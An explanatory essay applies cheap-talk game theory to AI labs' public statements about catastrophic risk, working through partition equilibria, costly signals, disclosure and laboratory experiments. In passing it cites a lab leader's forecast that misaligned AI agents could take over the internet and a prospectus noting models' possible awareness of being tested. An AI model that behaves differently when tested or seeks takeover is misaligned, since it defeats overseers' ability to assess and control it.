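# Cheap talk theory and AI labs' public statements about catastrophic risk

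## What makes a risk statement cheap talk

In economics and game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, is not binding, and cannot be verified by the listener. Many public statements by AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, come close to this. For example, a lab might announce that its technology could cause a catastrophe, or that its newest model is safe to release. The lab has seen test results, incident reports and internal forecasts that its audience has not. Regulators, investors and rival companies must still decide how to respond to the announcement, often with little else to go on.

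Economists have studied this situation since 1982, when Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of an informed expert who advises a decision-maker with somewhat different interests. Nothing in the model prevents the expert from lying, and how much the decision-maker learns depends mostly on how closely the two parties' interests align.

### A job applicant and an employer

Farrell and Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) begins with Sally, who applies to Rayco, a company with a demanding job and an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco doesn't and considers the two equally likely. Sally says something about herself, and Rayco then assigns her a job. In each cell below, the left number is the outcome's value to Sally and the right number is its value to Rayco.

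| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally is the sender, and her private information is the state. Rayco is the listener, who acts after hearing her. Her sentence is the message, the job assignment is the action, and the numbers are the payoffs. Sally's talk is cheap in the sense that her choice of words doesn't directly affect any payoff, but it still matters because Rayco may act on it.

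An equilibrium is a pattern of speaking and interpreting in which no sender gains by speaking differently and listeners draw correct inferences. Honesty is an equilibrium here because, if Rayco believes her, a low-ability Sally who claims high ability gets 0 instead of 1, and a high-ability Sally who claims low ability gets 0 instead of 2. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the sender wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

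Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, so that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from that job while Rayco still gets 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. She now wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so she will always claim high ability and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. If high and low ability are equally likely, Rayco can expect 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it gives her the undemanding one. If her ability is high, both then get 0, whereas Sally would have got 2 and Rayco 1 if Rayco had believed her.

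Most relations between labs and their audiences lie somewhere between these two versions. Suppose the sender is a lab and the listener is a regulator. The state, θ, is how strict a response the lab's evidence of risk warrants, on a scale from 0 (ordinary product rules) to 1 (halting development). The regulator chooses an action on the same scale. The bias, b, is how much stricter a response the lab wants than the regulator would choose with the same information, and it is negative when the lab wants a laxer one. If b = −0.1 and the evidence warrants 0.6, the lab wants the regulator to choose 0.5. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the bias is small but not zero, talk can still convey some information. In the resulting partition equilibrium, the regulator learns only which interval the state lies in.

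### Words, information and truth

A message is informative when the sender uses it in some states and avoids it in others, whatever its dictionary meaning. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and Rayco would place her correctly as long as it understood the code. She could even say "my ability is low" exactly when it is high, and vice versa. Rayco would still learn her ability, even though everything she said about it was false.

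This is also why every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to match her words to her ability, and Rayco is then right to ignore them. This holds whatever the payoffs are, even in the first version of the game, where both parties want Rayco to learn Sally's ability. Babbling there lowers Sally's average payoff from 1.5 to 0.5 and Rayco's from 2 to 1.5.

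Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in that first version. They argue that people who share a language start from a message's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a listener has good reason to dismiss a message because of the sender's incentives, but not merely because it is talk. No theorem proves this claim about how people behave. Farrell and Rabin rest it largely on introspection, and the one careful experiment they knew of on a common language and private information gave mixed support. If they are right, a regulator who dismisses a lab's warning with "they would say that anyway" needs to argue that the lab would give the warning whether or not it was true.

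Even where that argument succeeds, it shows only that the warning is uninformative, not that it is false. Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is 90% likely to be safe, and knows that the lab would call it safe whatever its tests had found. The lab's announcement should not change the regulator's estimate, yet it has a 90% chance of being true. An alarming statement that a lab would make on any evidence may likewise be correct. The lab's motives explain why the statement is uninformative, but they are not evidence that the danger is small.

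### Costly signals, disclosure, tests and commitments

A costly signal is an action that reveals information because it would cost too much for a sender with different information. In the second version of the job example, Sally always wants the demanding post. Being taken for a high-ability worker gains her 2 if her ability is high (2 instead of 0), but only 1 if it is low (2 instead of 1). If a training course costs her 1.5, she will take it only when her ability is high, so Rayco can rely on the certificate. If both kinds of applicant gained the same amount, Rayco could not use the course to tell them apart, whatever it cost.

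In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If every able candidate could freely show an authentic school record, an employer would infer that a candidate who withheld hers was less able. The economist Navin Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Between them are statements with a lying cost, which is a penalty or other loss that grows as the statement gets further from the truth. Kartik traces such costs to audits that may expose a misreport, the effort of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. In his model, senders almost always exaggerate, and listeners expect this and discount the claims.

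In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a test in advance and can neither alter nor hide the result. In the second version of the example, Rayco is willing to offer the demanding job once it is 75% sure that Sally's ability is high. Suppose that Sally, before she knows her own ability, picks an exam that all high-ability candidates and one in three low-ability candidates pass. Three-quarters of those who pass have high ability. By choosing this exam, and without lying, Sally raises her chance of getting the demanding job from zero to two in three, while Rayco's average payoff stays at 1.5.

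A binding commitment, such as a contract with damages, changes what the sender can do later or what the sender gains by doing it. Even without one, a speaker can have a reason to carry out a stated intention. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. For example, if Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is driving to, she goes there because she wants to eat with him and expects to find him there. A promise to work hard on a joint project is not self-committing if each partner gets 8 by slacking while the other works and 7 when both work. The speaker then has no reason to keep the promise, whether or not the partner believes it.

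### How cheap the labs' own statements are

Among the best-known statements by lab leaders, the *Statement on AI Risk* comes closest to pure cheap talk. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it on May 30, 2023. Its single 22-word sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement binds none of them, since it specifies no action, deadline or responsible party. An earlier open letter had called for a pause in AI development, and Altman had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement did not mention a pause, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted. Readers could check that the signatures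 were real, but they could not verify the statement itself, because no test result could contradict a view about what the world's priorities should be.

It is less certain that signing carried no penalty. The Center's preamble mentions how difficult people find it to voice such concerns, which suggests a social penalty, presumably a smaller one with each prominent name on the list. Signing was not automatic either, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. That difference between companies may reflect their leaders' beliefs or business interests as easily as any difference in evidence. Professors with no access to the labs' internal data also signed the same sentence, so it can have conveyed little of what only the labs knew. The Center's declared aim was instead to create "common knowledge" that many experts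 took the risk seriously, so that each of them would know that the others did and that the others knew it too. A public list of names can do this without transmitting any private evidence.

A stated probability of catastrophe is hardly easier to check than a general warning, though it looks more exact. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the labs' gamble, and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The website The State of AI identifies the colleague as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and says his estimate was for extinction within the decade. Suppose a listener finds a forecaster who says 10% and a forecaster who says 1% equally credible. If the period passes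 without extinction, the listener's confidence in the 10% forecaster should drop only from 50% to about 48%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Stating a number also doesn't commit the forecaster to any action. However, an employee may face consequences for publicly saying this about his company shortly before it sells shares. In that case the sender is the employee, whose interests can differ from the lab's.

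A conditional promise to slow down or stop requires nothing of a lab until the condition is met. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic can tell when its beliefs have changed, so an outsider could not catch the company breaking this promise. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Outsiders could at least partly observe whether that condition was met, but the newspaper Daily Sabah reported a widespread view that meeting it soon was nearly impossible.

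A chief executive's essay usually mixes several kinds of statement, which are better judged separately. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves AI models. This is a recommendation, which he could make without giving anything up and nobody could verify. He also worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This forecast has a date, but because it says only that agents "could be capable" of a takeover, a year without one would not disprove it. Finally, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Outsiders can see whether the evaluators have arrived, and by November Amodei reported that they had begun work. The commitment was voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it, but the essay's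 readers would see it do so. The commitment may also make Anthropic's later statements less like cheap talk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

The same essays contain claims of past sacrifice. In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Giving up revenue can be a costly signal, but the claim to have done so is cheap talk to any reader who can't see what the company gave up and why.

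The safety conclusion in a system card, the report that a lab publishes with a new model, is more credible because the card includes evidence. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests once the model is available, but they cannot repeat tests on unreleased versions or see the tests that the lab left out. The lab pays for testing whatever the tests find, so the expense alone does not signal a good result. Outsiders also cannot verify how the lab gets from the results to its conclusion. Anthropic told prospective investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that they are right, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Sometimes the lab cannot verify its conclusion either. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic calls its models' possible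 awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The basic cheap-talk model assumes that the sender knows the state, but here the lab only partly knows how safe its model is.

A prospectus, the document on which a company sells its shares, is the kind of risk statement furthest from cheap talk. Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering on November 18, 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose the risks to investors, who can sue over a material misstatement or omission. But a company risks a lawsuit by leaving out a serious danger and risks very little by adding a remote one to a long list. The warning about humanity is also conditional. As Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for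 Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* shows, the danger arises if developers build and operate advanced systems without enough safeguards and oversight. Investors therefore learn that Anthropic thought it unwise to omit the danger, but much less about how large Anthropic believes it to be.

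## How divergent interests limit what a lab can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) covers a wide class of preferences and probabilities, but many applications use one example from it that can be solved by hand. In it, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The lab learns θ and sends a message, and the regulator then chooses an action a. The regulator's loss is (a−θ)², so it wants a to equal θ. The lab's loss is (a−θ−b)², so it wants a to equal θ+b. Because the losses are squared, an action twice as far from a party's ideal is four times as bad. The message is cheap talk, so it does not directly affect either loss.

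Because losses are squared, a regulator that knows only that θ lies in some interval does best by choosing the average of the states in that interval, which is the midpoint. With no information, it chooses 0.5.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose b = 0.05 and the regulator believes what the lab says. A lab whose evidence warrants 0.60 wants an action of 0.65, so it says "0.65" and gets that action. Once the regulator works this out and subtracts 0.05 from whatever it hears, the lab says "0.70". No discount makes the lab report honestly, because the lab can raise its number to offset it without penalty.

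The argument holds for any code, numerical or not, that gives every state its own message. A lab at 0.60 would send the message for 0.65. Even with a bias as small as b = 0.001, the lab would still lie, because it gains slightly by lying and faces no penalty for it.

This depends on the lab being able to claim a slightly higher state than the true one. A lab with a moderate bias can be fully honest when its only possible lie is a big one. Suppose the evidence can only warrant 0.2 or 0.8, and the lab's bias is b = 0.2. A lab at 0.2 would like an action of 0.4. Honesty gets it 0.2, which is closer to 0.4 than the 0.8 it would get by lying, so it tells the truth. A lab at 0.8 has no reason to understate the danger either. Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture slides *Cheap Talk* give the general condition for full honesty with two states, which is that the bias must be smaller than half the distance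 between them.

When θ can take any value, such gaps have to come from the equilibrium itself. *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game* (Utgoff 2005) restates Crawford and Sobel's proof of this. For any two different actions that the regulator chooses in equilibrium, there is a state in which the lab is indifferent between them, so the lab's ideal action in that state lies between the two. The regulator's ideal action in that state also lies between them, because labs in higher states never prefer the lower action and labs in lower states never prefer the higher one. The two ideals are b apart, so the two actions must be at least that far apart. Only a limited number of such actions fit on the scale, so the lab can tell the regulator only which of a limited number of groups its evidence belongs to.

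### How long the intervals are

Each group is an interval, and the lab's indifference at the boundaries fixes the lengths. Consider a boundary between an interval of length x below it and one of length y above it. The regulator answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the lower action lies x/2 below the boundary and the upper action y/2 above it. A lab exactly at the boundary wants an action b above it. Its distance from the lower action is x/2 + b, and its distance from the upper action is y/2 − b. If one distance were smaller, labs just across the boundary would prefer their neighbours' message and the pattern would break down. The two must therefore be equal:

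x/2 + b = y/2 − b, so y = x + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If there are N intervals and the first has length x, their lengths add up to Nx + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. For a lab that wants a laxer response, the same condition holds with the size of the bias, |b|, in place of b.

The bias must therefore be below 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three, and 1/24 for four. With two intervals, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2b, so it moves towards zero as the bias b grows. When b is 1/4 or more, there is no lower interval and the lab sends the higher message whatever its evidence, so the regulator can learn nothing.

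That limit holds even when both parties would gain from a different action. If a lab with b = 0.3 has evidence that warrants an action of 0.1, it would like 0.4, which is milder than the 0.5 that the regulator chooses when it knows nothing. Both would gain if the regulator moved from 0.5 to 0.4. But only labs with evidence below 0.15 prefer 0.4 to 0.5, so a regulator that believed a request for 0.4 would infer that θ was below 0.15. It would then choose about 0.075, and all of those labs would rather have kept 0.5.

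Comparing the regulator's average loss with and without a set of messages shows how informative they are. Without messages, the average loss is 1/12, the variance of θ. With messages, each interval contributes one-twelfth of the cube of its length, as *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) sets out. The table gives the results for the largest possible number of intervals.

| Size of the bias | Number of intervals | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Share of the variance removed |
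|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With b = 0.05 there are three intervals, of lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The boundaries lie at 2/15 (about 0.13) and 7/15 (about 0.47), and the regulator's three actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A lab at the upper boundary wants about 0.52, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so it is indifferent between those two actions. The remaining loss is about 19% of what it would be without talk.

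When b = 0.2, there are two intervals, divided at 0.1. The regulator chooses 0.05 after the lower message and 0.55 after the higher one. Communication reduces the variance by only about 27%.

The lab doesn't fool the regulator on average in either case. Its wish for stricter rules makes its statements vaguer but doesn't make the rules stricter on average. With b = 0.2, the regulator chooses 0.05 a tenth of the time and 0.55 otherwise, which averages to 0.5, the same as the average of θ.

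The vagueness also hurts the lab, whose average loss is always the regulator's average loss plus b². With b = 0.2, the lab's average loss is about 0.10, but it would be 0.04 if the lab could commit to telling the truth in every state. Before seeing its evidence, the lab would therefore gladly accept a device that forced it to be honest, but once it has the evidence, it would usually prefer to shade its report.

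### Which messages are vague

The intervals lengthen in the direction of the lab's bias, so if the lab wants stricter rules, its reassurances are more precise than its warnings. With b = 0.2, the regulator learns from a reassurance that θ is below 0.1 and lowers its action from 0.5 to 0.05. From a warning, it learns only that θ is above 0.1 and raises its action to 0.55.

For a lab that wants laxer rules, the intervals are mirrored. Mark Dean's Columbia lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) work through this case, in which each interval is shorter than the one below it by four times the size of the bias. At b = −0.05, the boundaries are at about 0.53 and 0.87. At b = −0.2, there is one boundary, at 0.9, so the lab sends the reassuring message in the lowest 90% of states and the alarm only in the top 10%.

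| | Reassuring message covers | Regulator's action | Alarming message covers | Regulator's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab wants stricter rules (b = 0.2) | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Lab wants laxer rules (b = −0.2) | 0 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 |

The regulator should thus barely react when a lab that wants lax rules announces that its model is safe, because the lab could say this even when the evidence warrants an action of 0.85. When the same lab raises the alarm, the regulator should come close to halting development, because the lab would have kept quiet in any milder case. The regulator should do the opposite with a lab that wants strict rules, reacting strongly to reassurance and barely to alarm. The statement "this technology is extremely dangerous" therefore justifies an action of 0.95 when it comes from the lab that wants lax rules and 0.55 when it comes from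 the lab that wants strict ones.

The precise message is also the rare one. With a bias of 0.2 in either direction, the regulator hears the vague message nine times out of ten and moves its action by 0.05, and hears the precise message one time in ten and moves its action by 0.45. Nine-tenths of the benefit from talk comes from that rare message. A regulator may therefore have learned very little from years of reassurance by a lab that favors lax regulation, and still be right to keep listening in case the lab says something else.

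In equilibrium, a lab conveys no more by stating a number than by giving a general warning, because the regulator responds only to the interval the number falls in. Take the lab with b = 0.05 and suppose that its evidence warrants 0.75. It says "0.75", but the regulator answers any number above 0.47 with the same action, 0.73. If the regulator instead matched its action to the stated number, the lab would say "0.80" to get the action it prefers.

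A stated probability of catastrophe may work in the same way. To interpret a lab leader's "10%", a listener must ask what someone with the same interests would have said if the evidence had pointed to 3% or 30%. If that person would have said "about 10%" in both cases, the listener learns only that the leader's estimate is "high", however sincere the leader is.

Smith suggests that a stock analyst's "buy", "hold" and "sell" can be understood as the messages of a partition equilibrium. So can a manager's remark that a project is "going well", with no details. On this reading, a vague statement is sometimes the most informative one that a speaker with a stake in the outcome can credibly make, and pressing the speaker for a more precise figure would add no credible information.

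### When the regulator can only halt or continue

Regulators often can't choose from a continuous scale. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to halt a project, and the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40%. The lab knows the risk. The regulator wants to halt if the expected risk is 5% or more. Without information from the lab, it expects a risk of 20%, so it halts. The lab would halt only if the risk were at least t.

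A lab with t = 8% says "safe" whenever the risk is below 8%. The regulator knows this, so when it hears "safe," it expects a risk of 4%, halfway between 0 and 8%, and lets the project continue. When it hears "dangerous," it expects a risk of 24% and halts the project. The regulator believes the reassurance even though it knows that the lab tolerates more risk than the regulator does.

If the lab's threshold t is 20%, it says "safe" whenever the risk is below 20%. The regulator then estimates the risk at 10% and halts, because its own threshold is 5%. It does so even when the true risk is 1% and both parties would prefer to continue. With these probabilities, the regulator believes the lab if t is below 10%, twice the regulator's threshold.

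Asking the lab for an exact figure would not help. If the regulator let projects continue at a reported 4% and halted them at a reported 7%, a lab with t = 8% and a true risk of 7% would report 4%. The lab's reassurance is credible only because it covers risks of 7% as well as risks of 1%.

Because of this lumping, the regulator lets the project continue in 20% of cases with the 8% lab as its adviser, compared with 12.5% if it knew the risk. In the additional cases, the risk lies between 5% and 8%, and the regulator would have preferred to stop the project. The lab therefore shifts the regulator's decisions in its favour, which it could not do on average when the regulator could choose any action. Smith finds the same contrast in his version of the two models.

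Suppose the regulator values letting the project continue at 5 minus the risk in percentage points, so continuing is worth 4 at a 1% risk and −3 at an 8% risk. The 8% lab's advice is then worth 64% as much to the regulator as perfect information. That share falls to zero as t approaches 10%, so the regulator can still believe a lab with t = 9.9% but gains almost nothing from its advice.

A lab can also be stricter than the regulator. If t is 2%, its "safe" means an average risk of 1% and its "dangerous" an average of 21%, and the regulator follows both. The regulator then stops projects with risks between 2% and 5% that it would have allowed if it had known their risks. The advice is again worth 64% of perfect information, so in this example a lab that is three points too cautious is as useful as one that is three points too bold.

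The strict lab's warnings succeed partly because the regulator would have halted without them. Suppose instead that the risk lies between 0 and 8%, so the uninformed regulator expects 4% and lets projects continue. Every "safe" is now believable, but the warnings are in doubt. A lab that would halt at 1% says "dangerous" whenever the risk is above 1%, so the regulator hears the warning, expects a risk of 4.5%, and still lets projects continue. A lab needs credibility when it wants the regulator to do something it would not have done anyway.

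### What the model takes for granted

The example assumes that the regulator knows b. The same alarm justifies an estimate of 0.95 if b is −0.2 but only 0.55 if b is 0.2, so an outsider who isn't sure whether a lab gains from fear or from calm can't simply use either figure. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics for a related model with several dimensions, in which uncertainty about the sender's preferences rules out any informative talk.

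The lab and the regulator also share the same starting beliefs. In the halt-or-continue example, the rule of "twice the threshold" holds only because every risk from 0 to 40% is equally likely. If instead half of all projects have a risk between 0 and 2%, and the other half are spread evenly between 2% and 40%, the uninformed regulator expects a risk of 11% and still halts. But when the lab with t = 20% says "safe", the regulator expects only about 4.2% and lets the project continue, so the lab is now believable even though its interests and its statement haven't changed. Much of the dispute about whether to trust a lab's reassurances may therefore stem from different prior beliefs about how common dangerous systems are.

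If a lab and a regulator start from different beliefs, the difference acts much like a bias. The lab may care about safety as much as the regulator does and still find the same test results less alarming. It then wants a laxer response than the regulator would choose, which gives it the same reason to understate the risk as a lab that cares less about safety. So even if the regulator is confident that the lab's leaders mean well, that doesn't make the lab's statements fully credible.

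In cheap talk theory, a regulator's own sources of information don't guarantee that it will learn more from a lab's statements, even if they could help it catch exaggerations. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* describes a model by Ishida and Shimizu (2016) with two possible states, in which informative talk is impossible if the listener is sufficiently well informed, even when the two parties' preferences are close. This is probably because such a listener responds only slightly to the message, so the speaker can exaggerate a little without the risk of pushing the listener too far, which had kept the speaker honest. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* itself studies speakers who want the same action whatever the state, and finds that even a tiny amount of independent information on the listener's side can change the equilibria substantially. These results don't justify keeping regulators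 ignorant, because a regulator with good evidence of its own has less need of the lab's word.

The model assumes that the lab knows θ perfectly. Real labs do not know how dangerous their systems are, but the model can still describe them if θ stands for the response that the lab's evidence warrants, however weak that evidence is. With squared losses, the uncertainty that neither party can resolve adds the same amount to the loss whatever the regulator does, so it does not change the incentive to exaggerate. A poorly informed lab's estimates would tend to cluster in the middle of the scale, though, so the boundaries would move.

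Letting the lab decide how much to find out changes the result more. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) assumes that learning takes resources, that a less detailed investigation takes fewer, and that the listener can't see how much the speaker has learned. The speaker then tells the listener everything it knows, in every equilibrium and for almost any preferences, because it would not have used resources to learn a detail it was going to withhold. A lab can therefore be completely candid about its findings and still be very vague, because it has investigated only in as much detail as it expected to report. The result is weaker where a lab needs detailed tests for its own purposes, such as fixing the model, since it would then learn things it doesn't want to pass on.

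Finally, the model puts all evidence on one scale from lax to strict, but a lab that knows about several dangers can sometimes credibly say more by comparing them. The assumptions of squared losses and equal probabilities matter less. Changing them would move the boundaries, but in Crawford and Sobel's general model every equilibrium still amounts to reporting which interval the evidence falls in.

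### Which equilibrium to expect

The figures so far assume that the lab and the regulator use as many intervals as possible, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require this. Crawford and Sobel proved that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, used a counterexample to show that some statements in the proof were wrong. The theorem is correct, and they supplied a sound proof. The figures in the example above can be checked directly and don't depend on the faulty steps.

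With b = 0.05 there are three equilibria. In the first, the regulator ignores the lab and learns nothing. In the second, the lab sends one message for states below 0.4 and another for states above it, which removes 72% of the variance. In the third, the lab uses three messages, which remove 81%. Averaged over all states, both parties do best in the third, which is the usual reason for selecting the most informative equilibrium.

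Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find that reason compelling. The lab already knows its evidence when it speaks, so it no longer cares about the average over all states. For example, a lab at 0.45 wants an action of 0.5. It gets 0.5 if the regulator ignores what every lab says, but only 0.3 in the equilibrium with three messages. Labs with different evidence therefore disagree about which equilibrium is best.

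The standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what a listener may infer from an unexpected message, but any cheap talk equilibrium can be rewritten so that the lab sends each possible message some of the time, which leaves none unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test, which assumes that some messages always remain unused and that listeners must sometimes take a new one literally. In the example with squared losses and equal probabilities, this test rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

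Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". For a lab that wants stricter rules, an equilibrium passes if the lab with the least alarming evidence possible, at θ = 0, does not prefer having its evidence known to what it gets in that equilibrium. With b = 0.05, this lab would like an action of 0.05. A regulator who knew the truth would choose 0, which misses by 0.05. The equilibrium with three messages gives about 0.07, which misses by less than 0.02, so it passes. The action is 0.2 with two messages and 0.5 with no information. Both equilibria fail because the lab would rather have its evidence known. Chen and colleagues prove that only the most informative equilibrium passes in this example and in others that meet a common regularity condition.

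When labs want laxer rules, the condition applies at the other end, to the lab with the most alarming evidence possible. Suppose that b = −0.2 and the regulator ignores all talk, so it chooses 0.5. A lab at θ = 1 wants 0.8. If the regulator knew the truth, it would choose 1, which is closer to 0.8 than 0.5 is. The lab would therefore rather have the regulator know the truth than ignore all talk, even though it wants milder rules than its evidence warrants.

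One reason Chen and colleagues give for requiring an equilibrium to satisfy the condition is that the speaker may hold a limited kind of proof. A lab that wants lax rules, for example, might be able to prove that the danger is at least as great as it says, but not that the danger is smaller. It could release the record of an incident, but no record can show that nothing else went wrong. If this sort of proof is available, the equilibria that satisfy the condition survive and the others do not. Proof in the other direction, that the danger is no greater than the lab says, would have a much larger effect. The safest labs would offer it first, the next safest would follow, and eventually the regulator would learn the true level of danger at every lab.

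Their other justifications add small imperfections to the model. In one version, there is a slight chance that the lab always tells the truth and a slight chance that the regulator believes whatever it hears. In another, lying slightly lowers the lab's payoff. As these imperfections shrink towards zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the condition. The proofs cover only equilibria in which labs with more alarming evidence never make milder statements. For the version that penalises lying, Chen and colleagues say they do not know what happens in other equilibria. Dilmé reaches a similar conclusion. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, he changes the Crawford–Sobel model so that communicating slightly lowers payoffs, and finds that only highly informative equilibria survive.

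Which equilibrium to expect isn't fully settled. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a different criterion, which selects the informative equilibrium in some simple cheap-talk games but can't single out the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model. The case for the most informative equilibrium is good, but it depends on which small imperfections one finds realistic.

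The most informative equilibrium sets an upper limit on what an adviser can convey, and *Truthful AI Advisors*, which tests language models as advisers, uses it for that reason. An adviser that conveys more intervals than the maximum is more forthcoming than the theory allows, but one that conveys fewer may be in another equilibrium. No equilibrium of the model lets a lab with a bias of 0.2 remove more than 27% of the regulator's uncertainty by talking, so a critic can argue for that limit without knowing which equilibrium the lab and regulator are in. Arguing that the regulator actually learns that much requires evidence that the two have settled on a common way of speaking and listening.

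## Whether people and companies behave as the theory predicts

Cheap-talk theory is hard to test on real companies because outsiders can't see what a speaker knows or how much the speaker gains by exaggerating. Experimenters control both in a laboratory, so they can check whether talk becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, and whether people convey as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows.

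### Students with a reason to exaggerate

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran an early direct test of the theory in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. The sender saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message, and the listener then chose a number from 1 to 4. As the bias, or gap between the players' interests, grew, messages became less informative and the listener's choice matched the sender's number less often. The drop in matches was weak between neighbouring levels of bias but clear between distant ones.

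*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports a sharper test. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the listener could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the state. The sender earned most when the listener's choice exceeded the state by a certain amount, called the bias, which both players knew. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played 20 to 31 rounds for money. No two people played each other more than once, and both players saw the true state after each round.

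The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means two numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | States the listener can tell apart in equilibrium | State and message: predicted / actual | Message and action: predicted / actual | State and action: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All five | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
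| 1.2 | 1–3 from 5–9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 from 3–9 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | None | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

Every correlation fell as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. Average earnings were also close to the predictions. With a bias of 2, for example, listeners averaged 84 points a round against a predicted 87, and senders averaged 75 against a predicted 72.

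But above a bias of 0.5, senders' messages followed the state, and listeners' actions followed the messages, more closely than predicted. Economists call this overcommunication. The evidence is clearest at a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the predictions for messages assume that a sender who lumps 1 and 3 together says "1" and "3" equally often. The predicted correlation between state and action doesn't depend on that assumption, and at those two biases the observed correlation was slightly lower than predicted.

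Cai and Wang also ran a session in which the sender had a 90% chance of seeing the true state and otherwise saw a random number. The 48 participants still overcommunicated, so the effect doesn't require certainty about the state, which AI labs rarely have. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among participants in Taiwan.

### Whether the listeners gained from their trust

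With a bias of 4, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. The average state in those rounds was 6.0, compared with about 5 overall, so even this common exaggeration carried some information. Listeners overreacted, choosing 6.6 on average. When senders said "5", the average state was 3.3, and listeners chose 4.3.

Listeners averaged 66 points a round, less than the 72 or so they would have earned by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. But the messages did contain useful information, since Cai and Wang's counts imply that a listener who knew how often each state occurred with each message could have averaged about 77. The actual listeners fell short partly because many trusted the messages too much, and partly because their responses varied widely. Some subtracted 4 from whatever number they heard.

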